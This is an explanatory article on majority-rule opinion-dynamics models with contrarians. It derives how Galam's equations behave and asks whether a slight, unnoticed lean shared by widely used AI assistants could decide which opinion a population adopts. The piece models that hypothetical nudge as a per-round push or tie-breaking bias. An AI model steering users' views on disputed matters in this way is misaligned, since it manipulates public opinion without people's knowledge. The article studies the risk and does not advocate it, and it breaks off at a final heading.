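# Could a small bias shared by AI assistants tip a population into one opinion? What majority-rule models with contrarians predict

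## What is a majority-rule opinion model, and what does symmetry breaking mean in it?

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people change one another's views and how those changes shape opinion across a population. Physicists have worked on it since the 1970s, according to the review *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). Mathematically, people who influence their neighbours resemble atoms in a piece of iron, which also influence their neighbours. In majority-rule models, which are among the simplest in the field, people meet in small groups and everyone adopts the opinion that most of the group held beforehand.

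Millions of people now consult a handful of AI assistants. Suppose those assistants lean slightly the same way on a disputed matter, nudging each user too little to notice. Physics-style models seem to imply that even a slight lean can decide the outcome if everyone shares it. Galam (2024) gives the starkest version in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking, Group Decision Making and Beyond*, where people are wholly indifferent between several options and an infinitesimal uniform pressure makes them all choose the same one. That argument assumes people have no prior opinion and do not talk to each other. When people already disagree and discuss the matter, the outcome depends on how discussion works, which the majority model describes precisely but crudely.

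### From voting to opinions

The French physicist Serge Galam helped found sociophysics and gave the field its name. In his memoir *Sociophysics*, he traces its founding to a 1982 paper on strikes that he wrote with two fellow doctoral students at Tel Aviv University. Treating people like atoms so offended the physics department that its chairman locked the typescript away. In 1986 Galam turned to voting in hierarchies. In his model, groups of three each elect a representative by majority, the representatives form new groups of three and elect the next level, and so on up to a president. A side with 43% support at the bottom has practically no representatives left after seven levels.

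Galam introduced the opinion version in 2002 in *Minority Opinion Spreading in Random Geometry*, which imagines a public arguing over a reform in offices, houses, bars and restaurants. Each person counts for one argument, and the larger side in each gathering convinces the rest. The equation is the same as in the voting model, but it now describes changes of opinion instead of election results. Galam (2008), in *Sociophysics*, illustrates the difference with nine people in three groups: AAB, BAB and AAA. In the voting model, the groups elect an A, a B and an A, who then elect an A as president, and nobody changes their mind. In the opinion model, the groups become AAA, BBB and AAA, so two people have changed their minds.

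### One round in groups of three

Let p be the share of the population that holds opinion A; the rest hold B. Galam (2026), in *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics*, sets out one round of the model in four steps:

1. The population splits at random into groups of three.
2. Each group finds its majority opinion.
3. All three members adopt it.
4. Everyone returns to the pool, ready for a new random split.

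Groups of three are convenient because they can contain a minority but cannot tie. Groups of two or four need an extra rule for ties, and that rule can favour one side.

With only two opinions, a group of three can have four compositions. If each member holds A with probability p, independently of the other two, the probabilities are these:

| Group before discussion | Possible orders | Probability | Group afterwards |
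|---|---|---|---|
| Three A | 1 | p³ | All A |
| Two A, one B | 3 | 3p²(1 − p) | All A |
| One A, two B | 3 | 3p(1 − p)² | All B |
| Three B | 1 | (1 − p)³ | All B |

The first two rows end in A, so A's share after the round, written p', is their sum:

p' = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

Only the mixed groups change anyone's mind. A group with two A's converts one B, and a group with two B's converts one A. A gains from the round if the first kind of group is the more common, which happens exactly when A already has more than half the population. The algebra agrees. Lanchier and Taylor (2013), in *Galam's bottom-up hierarchical system and public debate model revisited*, factorise the change in one round, which amounts to

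p' − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is zero only when p is 0, 1/2 or 1. Between 0 and 1/2 it is negative, so A loses support, and between 1/2 and 1 it is positive, so A gains support. The values 0 and 1 are therefore attractors, meaning that the population moves towards them and stays there. The value 1/2 is a tipping point that separates the starting points that lead to unanimous B from those that lead to unanimous A.

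In *Contrarian Deterministic Effect*, Galam follows a population that starts with 45% for A. The chance that all three members of a group support A is 0.45³, about 9.1%. The chance that two support A and one supports B is 3 × 0.45² × 0.55, about 33.4%. A therefore has 42.5% after one round. Repeating the calculation gives rounded percentages of 43, 39, 34, 26, 17, 8, 2 and 0 over eight rounds. A's support falls to about zero even though B's supporters argue no better than A's and the rule treats both opinions alike.

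The pace of the decline deserves attention, since it bears on whether a change of opinion would look sudden. A loses between two and three points in the first round and about nine in each of the fifth and sixth. The reason is easier to see in terms of the lead, m = 2p − 1, which is A's share minus B's. Substituting p = (1 + m)/2 into the update equation gives, as a derivation,

m' = (3m − m³)/2

When the lead is small, m³ is negligible and each round multiplies the lead by about 1.5. B's ten-point lead becomes fifteen points, then twenty-two. Near the end, when the losing side has only a small share q, its next share is about 3q², because a minority member keeps their opinion only if their group includes another minority member. This is why the losing side's share falls from 8% to 2% to less than 0.1%.

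This amplification comes from the majority vote, not from social influence alone. Lanchier and Taylor also work out a milder rule, under which a group with two A's and one B settles on A with probability two thirds instead of with certainty. A's chance of eventually winning the whole population then equals its starting share, so a side that begins with 45% wins 45% of the time. Under majority rule in a large population, that side practically never wins. The voter model, in which a person copies one randomly chosen neighbour, has the same property as the milder rule when everyone has the same number of neighbours, as Redner (2018) shows in *Reality Inspired Voter Models*. Applying the majority model to a real public therefore requires some reason to believe that people follow the larger side more than in proportion to its size.

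### Symmetry and how it breaks

The update equation keeps the same form if the labels A and B are swapped throughout. Opinions are symmetrical in this sense when nothing in the model favours either one. Starnini and colleagues contrast this with cases where one opinion has a special status, such as being the status quo. Despite this symmetry, the model's attractors are states in which everyone holds the same opinion. When a population with no built-in preference ends up favouring one side, physicists call it spontaneous symmetry breaking. The population's starting state or chance determines which side it favours. The term comes from the study of matter, where it explains how atoms that act only on their near neighbours can all end up pointing the same way.

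In the 45% run, the starting split determined which opinion won. If the population instead starts exactly evenly split, with p = 1/2, the equation gives 1/2 after every round, so neither opinion ever wins. But a real population has a finite number of members, N, and its random groups will almost never contain exactly as many A majorities as B majorities, just as ten million coin tosses will almost never give exactly five million heads. This chance imbalance typically gives one opinion a lead of the order of √N people, or 1/√N as a fraction of the population. In a population of ten million, that is roughly 3,000 people, or 0.03 percentage points.

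The majority rule then amplifies this chance lead as it would any other. If we iterate the equation from a lead of 0.03 points, the lead stays below three points for about eleven rounds, during which an ordinary opinion poll could hardly distinguish it from a tie. It passes ten points at about the fifteenth round, and by about the twenty-fourth the losing opinion has no supporters left. If the same population started again from the same even split, the other side would be just as likely to win.

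Krapivsky and Redner's *Dynamics of Majority Rule in Two-State Interacting Spins Systems* solves exactly for how A's chance of winning depends on its head start, in a variant where one random group of three meets at a time. In a large population, that chance depends only on the head start in people divided by √N, and it follows the cumulative normal curve. For a population of one million, √N is 1,000, so the formula implies that a head start of 1,000 people (500,500 against 499,500) gives A an 84% chance. A head start of 3,000 people, which is a 50.15% share, makes victory almost certain, at 99.9%.

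Outcomes are far less predictable in small populations. Lanchier and Taylor's exact formula for any population size implies that among nine people, a majority of five to four wins only about 66% of the time. Toral and Tessone, in *Finite size effects in the dynamics of opinion formation*, found the same dependence on size when they simulated Galam's model with groups of mixed sizes and populations of between a thousand and a million people. The outcome was uncertain only within about 1/√N of the tipping point, where N is the population size. They warn against applying results for infinite populations to social systems, which often have only hundreds or thousands of members. That warning matters for a village or a professional association. For a national public, the uncertain range is so narrow that almost any steady influence, however weak, could carry opinion across it, which is why a slight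 shared bias attracts attention.

### Why the shuffling matters

The probabilities in the table assume that opinions within a group are independent, so knowing that one member holds A tells you nothing about the other two. Random grouping ensures this in the first round. Every group ends its discussion unanimous, so without reshuffling, the opinions would no longer be independent in the second round. If the same groups of three met again, no one would change their opinion, and the run that started at 45% would stay at 43%. Reshuffling makes the opinions in each new group independent again, so the same equation applies with the new value of p.

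For this reason Galam (2026), in *Contrarian Majority Dynamics*, objects to the common description of the equation as a mean-field approximation, which replaces each individual's surroundings with an average. He argues that the equation follows exactly from the rules and omits no correlations, because the reshuffling has already destroyed them. Toral and Tessone count the assumption that any two people are equally likely to meet as itself a mean-field one, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. Galam is right about the model as he defines it, but lasting ties between the same people bring the correlations back, and an exact solution of a model in which everybody mixes with everybody is not evidence that people do so. Redner calls that setting "obviously unrealistic", though he adds that real social networks contain long-range links and may resemble it more than they resemble a regular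 grid.

Even within the model, the calculation is exact only for a very large population. Gärtner and Zehmakan (2019), in *Phase Transition in Democratic Opinion Dynamics*, point out that seats filled from a finite population are not quite independent, because once an A supporter has taken one seat, slightly fewer remain for the others. This changes the probabilities by an amount on the order of 1/N, where N is the population size, which is negligible for a million people. Assuming independent seats, they proved Galam's conjecture that in groups of three, an initial majority that exceeds one half by any fixed share leads to unanimity for that side, with a probability that approaches certainty as the population grows. The number of rounds needed rises only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the population, so a country would need barely more rounds than a town.

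### A deliberately crude picture

Galam's model is a deliberate simplification of public debate. In the paper with the 45% run, he describes himself as "doing some crude approximations, to enlighten essential features" of something much more complicated. In the basic version, everyone holds one of two opinions, is equally persuasive, and switches sides whenever outnumbered in their group. Later versions relax the last assumption, for instance by adding contrarians, who take the side opposite to their group's majority. Redner writes that the related voter models "might be viewed as instructive theoretical games" until someone calibrates their parameters with real social data, and the same applies to Galam's model.

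The model does not specify how long a round lasts. In 2002 Galam supposed about one discussion a day and concluded that a public could turn wholly against a popular reform in less than two weeks. In the later paper he assumed that a round takes some number of days and concluded that an election campaign ends long before opinion becomes unanimous. For example, in the run that starts with 45% support for A, a vote after two rounds would give A 39%. The equation is compatible with both assumptions, so it does not determine whether a change that takes eight rounds is fast or slow.

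The basic model also leaves out advisers who keep influencing people during the discussion. Galam's 2008 review separates outside influences, including the mass media, from discussions among people, and includes outside influences only in the initial share of people holding each opinion. Under this approach, an AI assistant that moved support for A in a large population from 49.9% to 50.1% before the first round would reverse the final result, while one that moved it from 40% to 45% would change only how long A takes to disappear. Modeling an assistant that people consult in every round requires a separate term in the equation.

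## Do contrarians make a uniform opinion more or less likely?

Galam added contrarians to the majority model in *Contrarian Deterministic Effect* and found that even a few of them rule out a uniform opinion. Contrarians argue in the group like anyone else, then turn against its majority, whichever side that is, once the group has settled. They do this after every discussion, so they too need their own term in the equation. A few contrarians still leave one side with a large majority, but in groups of three, once they make up more than a sixth of the population, opinion moves to an even split.

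### From unanimity to a large majority

Let c be the share of people who act as contrarians in any one round, and let M be the share of people whose group has an A majority. In the basic model, M = 3p² − 2p³. In groups with an A majority, everyone except the contrarians ends up with A. In groups with a B majority, only the contrarians do. A's new share is therefore

p' = (1 − c)M + c(1 − M) = (1 − 2c)(3p² − 2p³) + c

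If everyone holds A, then p = 1 and the share holding A in the next round is 1 − c. With 10% contrarians, a tenth of the population switches opinion in that round, and some people switch for any c above zero.

The resting point is easier to find from the lead, m, which majority rule turns into (3m − m³)/2. Contrarians then carry a fraction c of each side across to the other, which multiplies the lead by 1 − 2c. This gives, as a derivation,

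m' = (1 − 2c)(3m − m³)/2

The population comes to rest where the two effects cancel. Setting m' equal to m gives m² = (1 − 6c)/(1 − 2c), which is Galam's formula for the attractors in another form. The side that starts ahead still wins, because the tipping point stays at 1/2, but it wins by less:

| Contrarians | Larger side settles at | Smaller side settles at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
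| 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 5% | 94% | 6% |
| 10% | 85% | 15% |
| 15% | 69% | 31% |
| 16% | 62% | 38% |
| One sixth (16.7%) | 50% | 50% |

With 10% contrarians, the smaller side keeps 15% of the population. Its share is larger than the contrarians' because, in about 6% of groups, two or three of its members happen to form a majority and win over anyone who disagrees.

### Where the majority disappears

Galam tests whether an even split is a tipping point or an attractor by starting a population just off it. Each round multiplies the population's small distance from 1/2 by the slope of the update equation at the midpoint, 3(1 − 2c)/2. With 10% contrarians (c = 0.10), the slope is 1.2 instead of the basic model's 1.5, so small leads grow more slowly. The slope falls to 1 at c = 1/6, and beyond that small leads shrink. With 20% contrarians, the slope is 0.9, and even a population that starts with 90%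 for A ends up evenly split.

Contrarians also slow the debate down. In Galam's run that starts with 45% for A, support for A takes 17 rounds to settle at 15% when 10% of the population are contrarians, while the debate ends in eight rounds without them. After five rounds, A still has 38% with contrarians, compared with 17% in the basic model. A campaign that lasts only a few rounds would therefore leave both sides fairly close to where they began.

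A small change in the share of contrarians can have a large effect on the final outcome without causing a sudden shift in the polls. Between 15% and 16.7% contrarians, the larger side's resting level falls from 69% to 50%, but the pull towards the new resting level is weakest just past the threshold. Suppose a population has settled at 69% for A with 15% contrarians, and the share of contrarians then rises to 18%. When we iterate the equation, we find that A still has about 60% after ten rounds.

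If contrarians outnumber conformists, 1 − 2c becomes negative and the lead changes sides every round. Toth and Galam (2021) show in *Deviations from the Majority* that these swings die away when the contrarian share is between 1/2 and 5/6 and persist above 5/6. Galam (2025) calculates in *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics* that with 90% contrarians, support for A ends up alternating between 15% and 85%. He concedes that a public of mostly contrarians sounds socially awkward, and it is hard to think of a political issue that would fit.

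### One sixth is not a universal number

The threshold depends on how strongly discussion amplifies a lead. Write λ for the factor by which one round of majority rule multiplies a small lead. Contrarians cancel that growth when λ(1 − 2c) = 1, so the critical share is

c = ½(1 − 1/λ)

For an odd group size r, Galam calculates λ by multiplying (2i − r) by the number of ways to choose i people from r, adding the results for every majority size i, and dividing the total by 2 to the power r − 1. In groups of five, a majority can be three, four or five people, so λ = (1 × 10 + 3 × 5 + 5 × 1)/16 = 1.875. The critical share is then 7/30, or about 23%.

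| Group size | λ | Critical contrarian share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (fair tie-breaking) | 1 | 0% |
| 3, or 4 with fair tie-breaking | 1.5 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 1.875 | 23.3% |
| 9 | 2.46 | 29.7% |

The text of Galam's original paper gives the critical share of contrarians as 0.33 for groups of five, and his *From 2000 Bush-Gore to 2006 Italian elections* repeats the figure. This must be a mistake, because his own formula gives 0.23. The critical share also rises with group size, so the value for five cannot exceed the 0.30 that he correctly gives for nine. *Interaction size and dissent tolerance in majority-rule dynamics with collective reversal* (Muslim, NQZ and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check. In its model, a whole group reverses its verdict together, which on average moves as many people as separate defections would. When every majority can trigger a reversal, the formula gives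 1/6, 7/30 (about 0.23) and 0.30 for groups of three, five and nine.

When people meet in pairs and settle disagreements with a fair coin, the majority does not grow, so even a few contrarians eventually bring the population to an even split. In very large groups, the critical share of contrarians approaches one half.

The threshold also depends on how people persuade each other. Gambaro and Crokidakis (2017), in *The influence of contrarians in the dynamics of opinion formation*, studied a model in which people influence each other in pairs and can also be neutral. In that model, about 7% contrarians are enough to prevent any majority, even when conformists hold their views as firmly as the model allows. Simulations with three-person interactions gave about the same figure. The one-sixth threshold is therefore specific to strict majority rule in groups of three or four, and isn't a general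 property of public opinion.

### An even split in which people keep changing sides

In this model, individuals in an evenly split population keep switching opinions, with equal numbers moving in each direction. Galam therefore calls the division "not frozen but fluid".

We can also calculate how many people switch sides each round from the equation's assumptions. A person is outvoted only if both other members of the group hold the opposite view. Averaged over the population, the chance of that is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Conformists switch when they are outvoted, and contrarians switch when they are not. At an even split with 20% contrarians, the share of people who switch each round is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75, or 35%. At the stable 85–15 majority with 10% contrarians, it is a fifth. Detecting this switching would require interviewing the same people repeatedly,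 because polls that draw a fresh sample each time would show no movement in either case.

Galam used the even split to explain close elections. If the share of contrarians exceeds the threshold, debate pulls both sides towards 50% wherever they started, and chance fluctuations or counting errors decide the winner. He called this the "hung elections scenario" and interpreted the American presidential election of 2000 and the German federal election of 2002 as examples. Al Gore won 48.4% of the national vote in 2000 and George W. Bush 47.9%, and Bush took the decisive state of Florida by 537 votes. In Germany, the two largest parties won 38.5% each. Galam argued that contrarian behaviour made these results inevitable and that more would follow. He later added the German election of 2005 and the Italian election of 2006 as examples.

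Galam did not test this interpretation. He had no separate measurement of how many voters in either country were contrarians, and close votes have other possible causes, such as two parties that each adjust their programme until it attracts about half the electorate. Bush beat John Kerry by about 2.5 points in 2004, and Galam reconciled this exception with his theory by attributing it to a videotape that Osama bin Laden released days before the vote. He claimed that an election two weeks later would have been hung.

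The size of the American margin is another difficulty. With 20% contrarians, each round chance shifts the lead by roughly √N votes, where N is the number of voters, while the pull towards the middle removes only a tenth of the existing lead. It follows that chance leads build up to two or three times √N, which is 20,000 to 30,000 votes in an electorate of 105 million. Gore's national lead was about half a million. The model could produce that margin only if opinion was still moving towards an even split, or if the contrarian share was very close to the threshold.

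### Contrarians who respond to the size of the majority

The models so far assume that a contrarian is equally likely to defect from a unanimous group and from a divided one. Toth and Galam dropped that assumption, as Galam did again in 2026. In groups of three, they use one contrarian rate for groups that began 3–0 and another for groups that began 2–1. An even split becomes the only attractor when the two rates add up to more than 1/3. If the rates are equal, each must exceed 1/6, as before.

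Near an even split, the rates count equally because defections from unanimous groups and from divided groups reduce the overall lead by the same amount. Only a quarter of groups are unanimous and three quarters are divided 2–1, but the majority leads by three people in a unanimous group and by one in a divided group.

The two rates, however, have very different effects on whether a uniform opinion can last. If contrarians defect only from 2–1 groups, at a rate below 1/3, unanimity becomes an attractor again. These contrarians only join dissenters who have already spoken up, so they can't break unanimity once it forms. If instead 10% of people defect from unanimous groups and nobody defects from divided ones, their willingness to dissent alone prevents a uniform opinion, and the population settles at about 90% to 10%. Toth and Galam suggest that a larger majority may strengthen contrarians'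 resolve, which would prevent unanimity, but they assume this rather than measure it.

In larger groups, people who object only to unanimity have much less influence on the balance between the sides, because few such groups are unanimous. Near an even split, only one in sixteen groups of five is. Muslim and colleagues show that even if every unanimous group reversed its verdict, groups of five or more would still produce a majority in the population. If groups of five that split 4–1 can reverse as well, a reversal rate of 35% is enough to force the population to an even split.

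In groups of five, unlike groups of three, a population can settle at unanimous A, unanimous B or an even split, depending on where it starts. Toth and Galam found that this happens when people defect only from 3–2 majorities, and do so more than 70% of the time. At a rate of 80%, their formula implies that a side must start above about 72% to win everyone over, while a side that starts with 60% falls back to 50%. Contrarians can therefore keep a narrow majority from becoming unanimous without stopping an overwhelming one, though defection rates that high seem unlikely in ordinary conversation.

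### Passing moods, fixed characters and random noise

In the equation, being contrarian is a behaviour that anyone may show in one round and not in the next. Galam writes in *Contrarian Majority Dynamics* that the same equation applies when the contrarians are always the same people. A derivation shows that this is true only for the first round, because from the second round on, permanent contrarians no longer hold the same mix of opinions as everyone else.

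If everyone starts with A and the same 20% of people are always contrarian, then after one round the contrarians all hold B and A has 80%, as in the published equation. In the second round, a conformist keeps A unless both other members of the group hold B, so 96% do. A contrarian, who now holds B, switches to A unless both other members hold A, so 36% do. A's share is then 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36, or 84%, compared with 74% from the published equation.

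If we continue the calculation, the gap widens until A settles at about 81% instead of 50%. Permanent contrarians are less disruptive because they tend to hold the minority view, help give it a majority in their group, and then abandon it.

An even split would require 37.5% of people to be permanent contrarians, compared with only a sixth if people turn contrarian at random. Near an even split, a person's chance of landing in an A-majority group depends on A's lead in the population, m, plus half its lead among people of their own type. At equilibrium, A's lead is therefore 2m among conformists and −2m/3 among permanent contrarians. If c is the share of permanent contrarians, these leads average to m when 2(1 − c) − 2c/3 = 1, which gives c = 3/8.

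Contrarians have a similar effect to heat in a magnet, which makes atoms point against their neighbours and, at a high enough temperature, destroys their common direction. Physicists have therefore often treated contrarian behaviour as a kind of social temperature, but Galam's 2026 paper proves that the two are not equivalent. In thermal equilibrium, every microscopic change is as frequent as its reverse, so the process would look the same run backwards. Galam tests this with a cycle of three states in one group: one A and two B's, then two A's and one B, then three B's, then back to the start. He multiplies the probabilities of the steps in each direction. The two products would be equal in equilibrium, but the forward product is (c/(1 − c))² times the backward one, which is 1/81 at c = 0.10. The process therefore has a direction in time, even when the overall shares of A and B stay constant.

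The proof is strongest when all group members update at once. When they update one at a time, Galam finds that the cycles balance, and his argument then depends on a mismatch between the balanced state and the group compositions that random reshuffling produces.

The result also does not distinguish contrarians from people who choose at random. If each member of a group ignores the group with probability 2c and tosses a fair coin instead, each ends up against the majority with probability c, exactly as in the contrarian model. A population with 10% contrarians therefore behaves just like one in which 20% of people toss coins in each round, and we could not tell them apart from a record of opinions. Disagreement can survive in this model even if nobody wants to disagree, as long as some people make up their minds independently of the group.

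The model treats the two opinions equally, though, only if the coin is fair and contrarians defect from both at the same rate. *Asymmetric contrarians in opinion dynamics* (Galam and Cheon, 2019) examines unequal rates. If 20% of people who hold A after discussion switch to B, and 22% of those who hold B switch to A, the population settles at 57% for A, whatever the starting split. With rates of 8% and 10%, the population can still settle on a majority for either opinion, but the tipping point for A falls from 50% to 46%, so A can start slightly behind and still win.

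## What does a small bias shared by everyone do to an evenly split population?

If an evenly split population has too few contrarians to hold it at 50%, chance decides which side wins. When everyone shares a small bias, the bias decides instead. In the majority model, the favored side wins in a large population even if the bias sets only one in every few thousand opinions per round. The size of its majority depends mainly on the contrarians.

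### Adding the assistant to the equation

Suppose that in each round an AI assistant sets a person's opinion to A with probability h, whatever that person's group thinks. Otherwise, discussion and contrarian behaviour work as before. The number h combines how many people consult the assistant with how often they adopt its view. If a fifth of the population consults it in a round and adopts its view one time in twenty, h is 1%. In an evenly split population, half of those people already hold A, so an h of 1% converts only 0.5% of the population per round.

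A's share after the round is

p' = h + (1 − h)[(1 − 2c)(3p² − 2p³) + c]

Rewriting this for the lead, m = 2p − 1, gives, as a derivation,

m' = h + (1 − h)(1 − 2c)(3m − m³)/2

Everyone the assistant reaches holds A, so they contribute a lead of 1 with weight h. Everyone else contributes the lead from the contrarian model, which is zero if the population starts evenly split. A then leads by h after one round, so an even split is no longer a resting point, however small h is.

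Galam and Cheon's unequal contrarians, who defect from A at a rate x and from B at a rate y, follow the same equation, with x = (1 − h)c and y = h + (1 − h)c. The push h is therefore the difference between the two rates, y − x. Their example with rates of 8% and 10% corresponds to a push of 2% and about 8% contrarians. They found that A settles at either 15% or 89%, and the equation above gives the same values. So we could not tell from a record of opinions whether an assistant was pushing people towards A or B's supporters were slightly more likely to defect than A's.

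### Where an even split ends up

Setting m' equal to m gives a cubic equation for the resting points. The table shows A's final share when a very large population starts at exactly 50%:

| Contrarians | No push | Push of 0.1% | Push of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% or 0%, by chance | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 94% or 6%, by chance | 94% | 94% |
| 10% | 85% or 15%, by chance | 85% | 86% |
| 15% | 69% or 31%, by chance | 69% | 71% |
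| One sixth (16.7%) | 50% | 57% | 64% |
| 20% | 50% | 50.5% | 54% |
| 25% | 50% | 50.2% | 52% |

With few contrarians, the push decides which side wins but has almost no effect on the margin. Discussion would have produced an 85–15 majority for one side anyway, and the push only ensures that the side is A. With many contrarians, discussion produces no majority on its own, and the push moves the final split only slightly away from 50–50. For a small push h and a contrarian share c, the final lead is then about 2h/(6c − 1), which is ten times the push at 20% contrarians and four times the push at 25%.

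Only the top row ends in a uniform opinion. Without contrarians, once everyone holds A, nobody switches to B, because the assistant never recommends it. When we iterate the equation with a push of 1%, A has 56% of the population after five rounds, 72% after eight and practically everyone after thirteen. A push of 0.1% delays this by only about six rounds, since each round multiplies a small lead by about 1.5. With 10% contrarians, the lead grows more slowly: A has 54% after five rounds, 62% after ten and 86% only after about 25. A short campaign would therefore end long before the assistant's full effect appeared.

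Under the voter model's copying rule, a one-sided push would also eventually produce the unanimity in the top row, but a push of 1% would take about 390 rounds to bring A to 99%, compared with 12 under majority rule. *Phase Transition of the k-Majority Dynamics in Biased Communication Models* (Cruciani, Quattropani and colleagues, 2020) proves that under copying, a push of any fixed strength overturns an opposing majority in a number of rounds that does not grow with the population. When there are contrarians, majority rule also gives A a much larger majority than copying does. With 10% contrarians and a push of 1%, copying would leave A with only 52%, while majority rule gives it 86%.

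### Why the response is strongest near one sixth

At exactly one sixth, contrarians cancel the growth that discussion gives to a small lead. A push then meets almost no resistance until the lead is large enough for the m³ term to matter. Putting c = 1/6 into the equation gives, as a derivation,

(1 − h)m³ = 3h(1 − m)

For a small push h, the final lead is therefore roughly the cube root of 3h, so it shrinks much more slowly than the push. A push of 1% produces a lead of 28 points, a push of 0.1% a lead of 14 points, and a push of 0.01% a lead of 6.5 points. In the last case, the assistant sets one opinion in ten thousand per round, and A still ends up with 53%. In the simplest theory of magnetism, a magnet at its critical temperature responds to a weak outside field in the same way.

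A population this sensitive responds slowly. A's lead grows by only about h per round at first. With a push of 1%, A has just under 55% after ten rounds and 59% after twenty. With a push of 0.1%, A has only 50.5% after ten rounds. The contrarian share would also have to stay close to one sixth the whole time, and nothing in the model keeps it there.

So far the assistant has always recommended A. A real one might recommend A only slightly more often than B, and a model of propaganda covers that case. Forgerini, Crokidakis and Carvalho (2023), in *Directed propaganda in the majority-rule model*, had advertising algorithms and AI in mind. In their model, all three members of a group follow the propaganda with probability q and follow their own majority otherwise. The propaganda favours one opinion in a fixed fraction of cases, which we can call s, and the other opinion in the rest. On average,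 A's new share is

p' = qs + (1 − q)(3p² − 2p³)

This model has no contrarians, but its equation has the same form as the one with a push and contrarians. The two match when q = h + 2c(1 − h) and qs = h + c(1 − h). A 1% push (h) with 10% contrarians (c) is therefore equivalent to an adviser that about 21% of people follow each round (q) and that recommends A 52.4% of the time (s). In both cases, an evenly split population ends at 86% for A. If a third of people followed the adviser each round and it recommended A 51% of the time, the population would end at 64% for A.

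Forgerini and colleagues found that unanimity survives only if there is no propaganda or if the propaganda always favours the same opinion. An assistant that leans slightly towards A therefore decides which opinion wins but also works against unanimity, because its recommendations of B keep creating dissenters, as contrarians do.

The push also complicates Galam's explanation of close elections, which depends on debate pulling both sides to exactly 50%. With 20% contrarians, a push of only 0.05% per round would produce a lead of about half a percentage point, so the predicted tie requires influences on the two sides to balance almost perfectly. Galam and Cheon describe the loss of the fifty-fifty outcome as their main result. Al Gore's national lead in 2000 was about half a point, which chance alone could not produce at that contrarian share, but this is not evidence that such a push existed.

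### How far the tipping point moves

A population that starts near 50% may still have a small majority for B. Whether the push can overcome it depends on the tipping point, at which the push towards A exactly offsets the growth of B's lead. For a small push and fewer than one sixth contrarians, a derivation puts the tipping point at approximately

p = 1/2 − h/(1 − 6c)

With no contrarians, a push of 1% lowers the tipping point from 50% to about 49.0%. With 10% contrarians, the exact equation gives a tipping point of 47.3% for the same push. Contrarians slow the growth of B's lead, so the push can offset a larger lead.

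If A starts with 48% support and the push is 1%, A loses when there are no contrarians. Its support drops to 46% after three rounds and 34% after seven, then settles at about 1%, the people whom the assistant has just reached. Adding 10% contrarians, who oppose every majority but favour neither side, makes A win. It gains a fraction of a point per round, takes the lead in the ninth round and eventually settles at 86%.

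Freitas, Vieira and Anteneodo (2019), in *Imperfect bifurcations in opinion dynamics under external fields*, found a similar effect in a different model, in which people influence each other in pairs and can be undecided. The outside influence acted with a probability of 5% and always favoured the same opinion. When 40% of interactions were contrarian, that opinion won from both starting points they tried. When only 10% of interactions were contrarian, it lost if it started with 20% support against 40% for the opposing opinion. They conclude that "contrarians make the field more effective" because they weaken the influence that people have on each other. The effect therefore does not seem to depend on groups of three or on strict majority rule.

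A tipping point also limits what a small push can do. Cruciani and colleagues analyse the push without contrarians, in a version where each person consults three randomly chosen contacts and adopts their majority view. They prove that, in an idealised, infinite network, the pushed opinion takes over completely unless the rival opinion's initial share is above a threshold, which is always more than one half. The pushed opinion therefore always takes over an evenly split population, but a large enough majority for the rival can resist any push below one ninth.

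### When chance outweighs the push

These results ignore the lead that one opinion gets by chance, which is of order 1/√N in a population of N people. Among ten million people, a push of 1% is about thirty times larger than that lead. But in a village of a thousand, the chance lead is typically about three points, and a push of 1% may fail to overcome it.

We can estimate the odds for a population with no contrarians that starts exactly evenly split. In one round, the random grouping shifts the lead by about 0.87/√N in either direction, while the push always adds h. Early shifts count for more than later ones, because discussion has more time to amplify them. If we weight the rounds accordingly, the pushes add up to the equivalent of a starting lead of 2h. The random shifts partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.77/√N. As a derivation, A's chance of winning is therefore the cumulative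 normal probability of about 2.6h√N:

| Population | Push per round | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 79% |
| 10 million | 0.001% | 53% |
| 10 million | 0.01% | 79% |
| 10 million | 0.03% | 99% |

In a country of ten million, an assistant that sets about one in every 3,000 opinions per round almost always determines the winner. In the thousand-person simulations by Freitas and colleagues, however, one run ended by chance in the opposite outcome from the one their equations predicted for its starting point.

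The push has this effect only because everyone shares it. Suppose ten million people each had their own adviser, with a 1% push equally likely to favour A or B. The advisers would influence just as many conversations, but their pushes would almost cancel, leaving a net push of around 0.0003%. As the population grows, the chance lead that a bias has to overcome shrinks in the same way, but a shared bias does not.

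### An assistant that only breaks ties

People may instead turn to an assistant only when discussion leaves them undecided. In the majority model, this can happen in groups of four, which split 2–2 in three eighths of cases when the population is evenly divided. Let k be the probability that a tied group settles on A. Without contrarians, the update equation is

p' = p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) + 6kp²(1 − p)²

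If k = 1/2, ties favour neither side and the equation reduces to the one for groups of three. We can therefore write the change in one round as the familiar change plus the effect of the tilt:

p' − p = p(1 − p)[2p − 1 + 6(k − 1/2)p(1 − p)]

The tipping point is where the bracket equals zero. As a derivation, this gives

1 − 2p = 6(k − 1/2)p(1 − p)

If ties go to A 55% of the time, the tipping point is 46.3%. If ties always go to A, it falls to 23.2%, so A can start with less than a quarter of the population and still win over everyone. Galam gives an equivalent formula and calls the result minority spreading. He attributes the bias in ties to prejudices that group members share but do not acknowledge. If all tied groups consulted the same assistant, its bias would enter the equation in the same way.

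A small tilt has a large effect in an evenly split population because tied groups are common there. With k = 0.55, it moves the lead by 3.75 points in the first round, as much as a direct push of 3.75% would. The effect shrinks as one side pulls ahead because fewer groups are tied, only about 5% when the population is split 90–10. A tie-breaking assistant can therefore decide a close contest, but it can never revive an opinion that nobody holds.

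When people meet in pairs, every disagreement is a tie. The change in A's share is then p(1 − p)(2k − 1), so any tilt towards A leads to unanimous A from any starting share above zero. There is no longer a tipping point because a divided pair has no majority to outweigh the tilt.

Azhari and Muslim (2023), in *The external field effect on the opinion formation*, simulated mass media that influence people only when a group is evenly divided. Four people try to persuade two others, and if the four are split two against two, the others adopt the media's opinion with a given probability. In the simulations, a probability of 20% lowered the tipping point from 50% to about 38%. Solving their stated rule gives about 45%, so the direction of the shift is better supported than its size. The range of starting points with an uncertain outcome narrowed as 1/√N, where N is the population size, just as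 it does without media.

### Tie-breaking combined with contrarians

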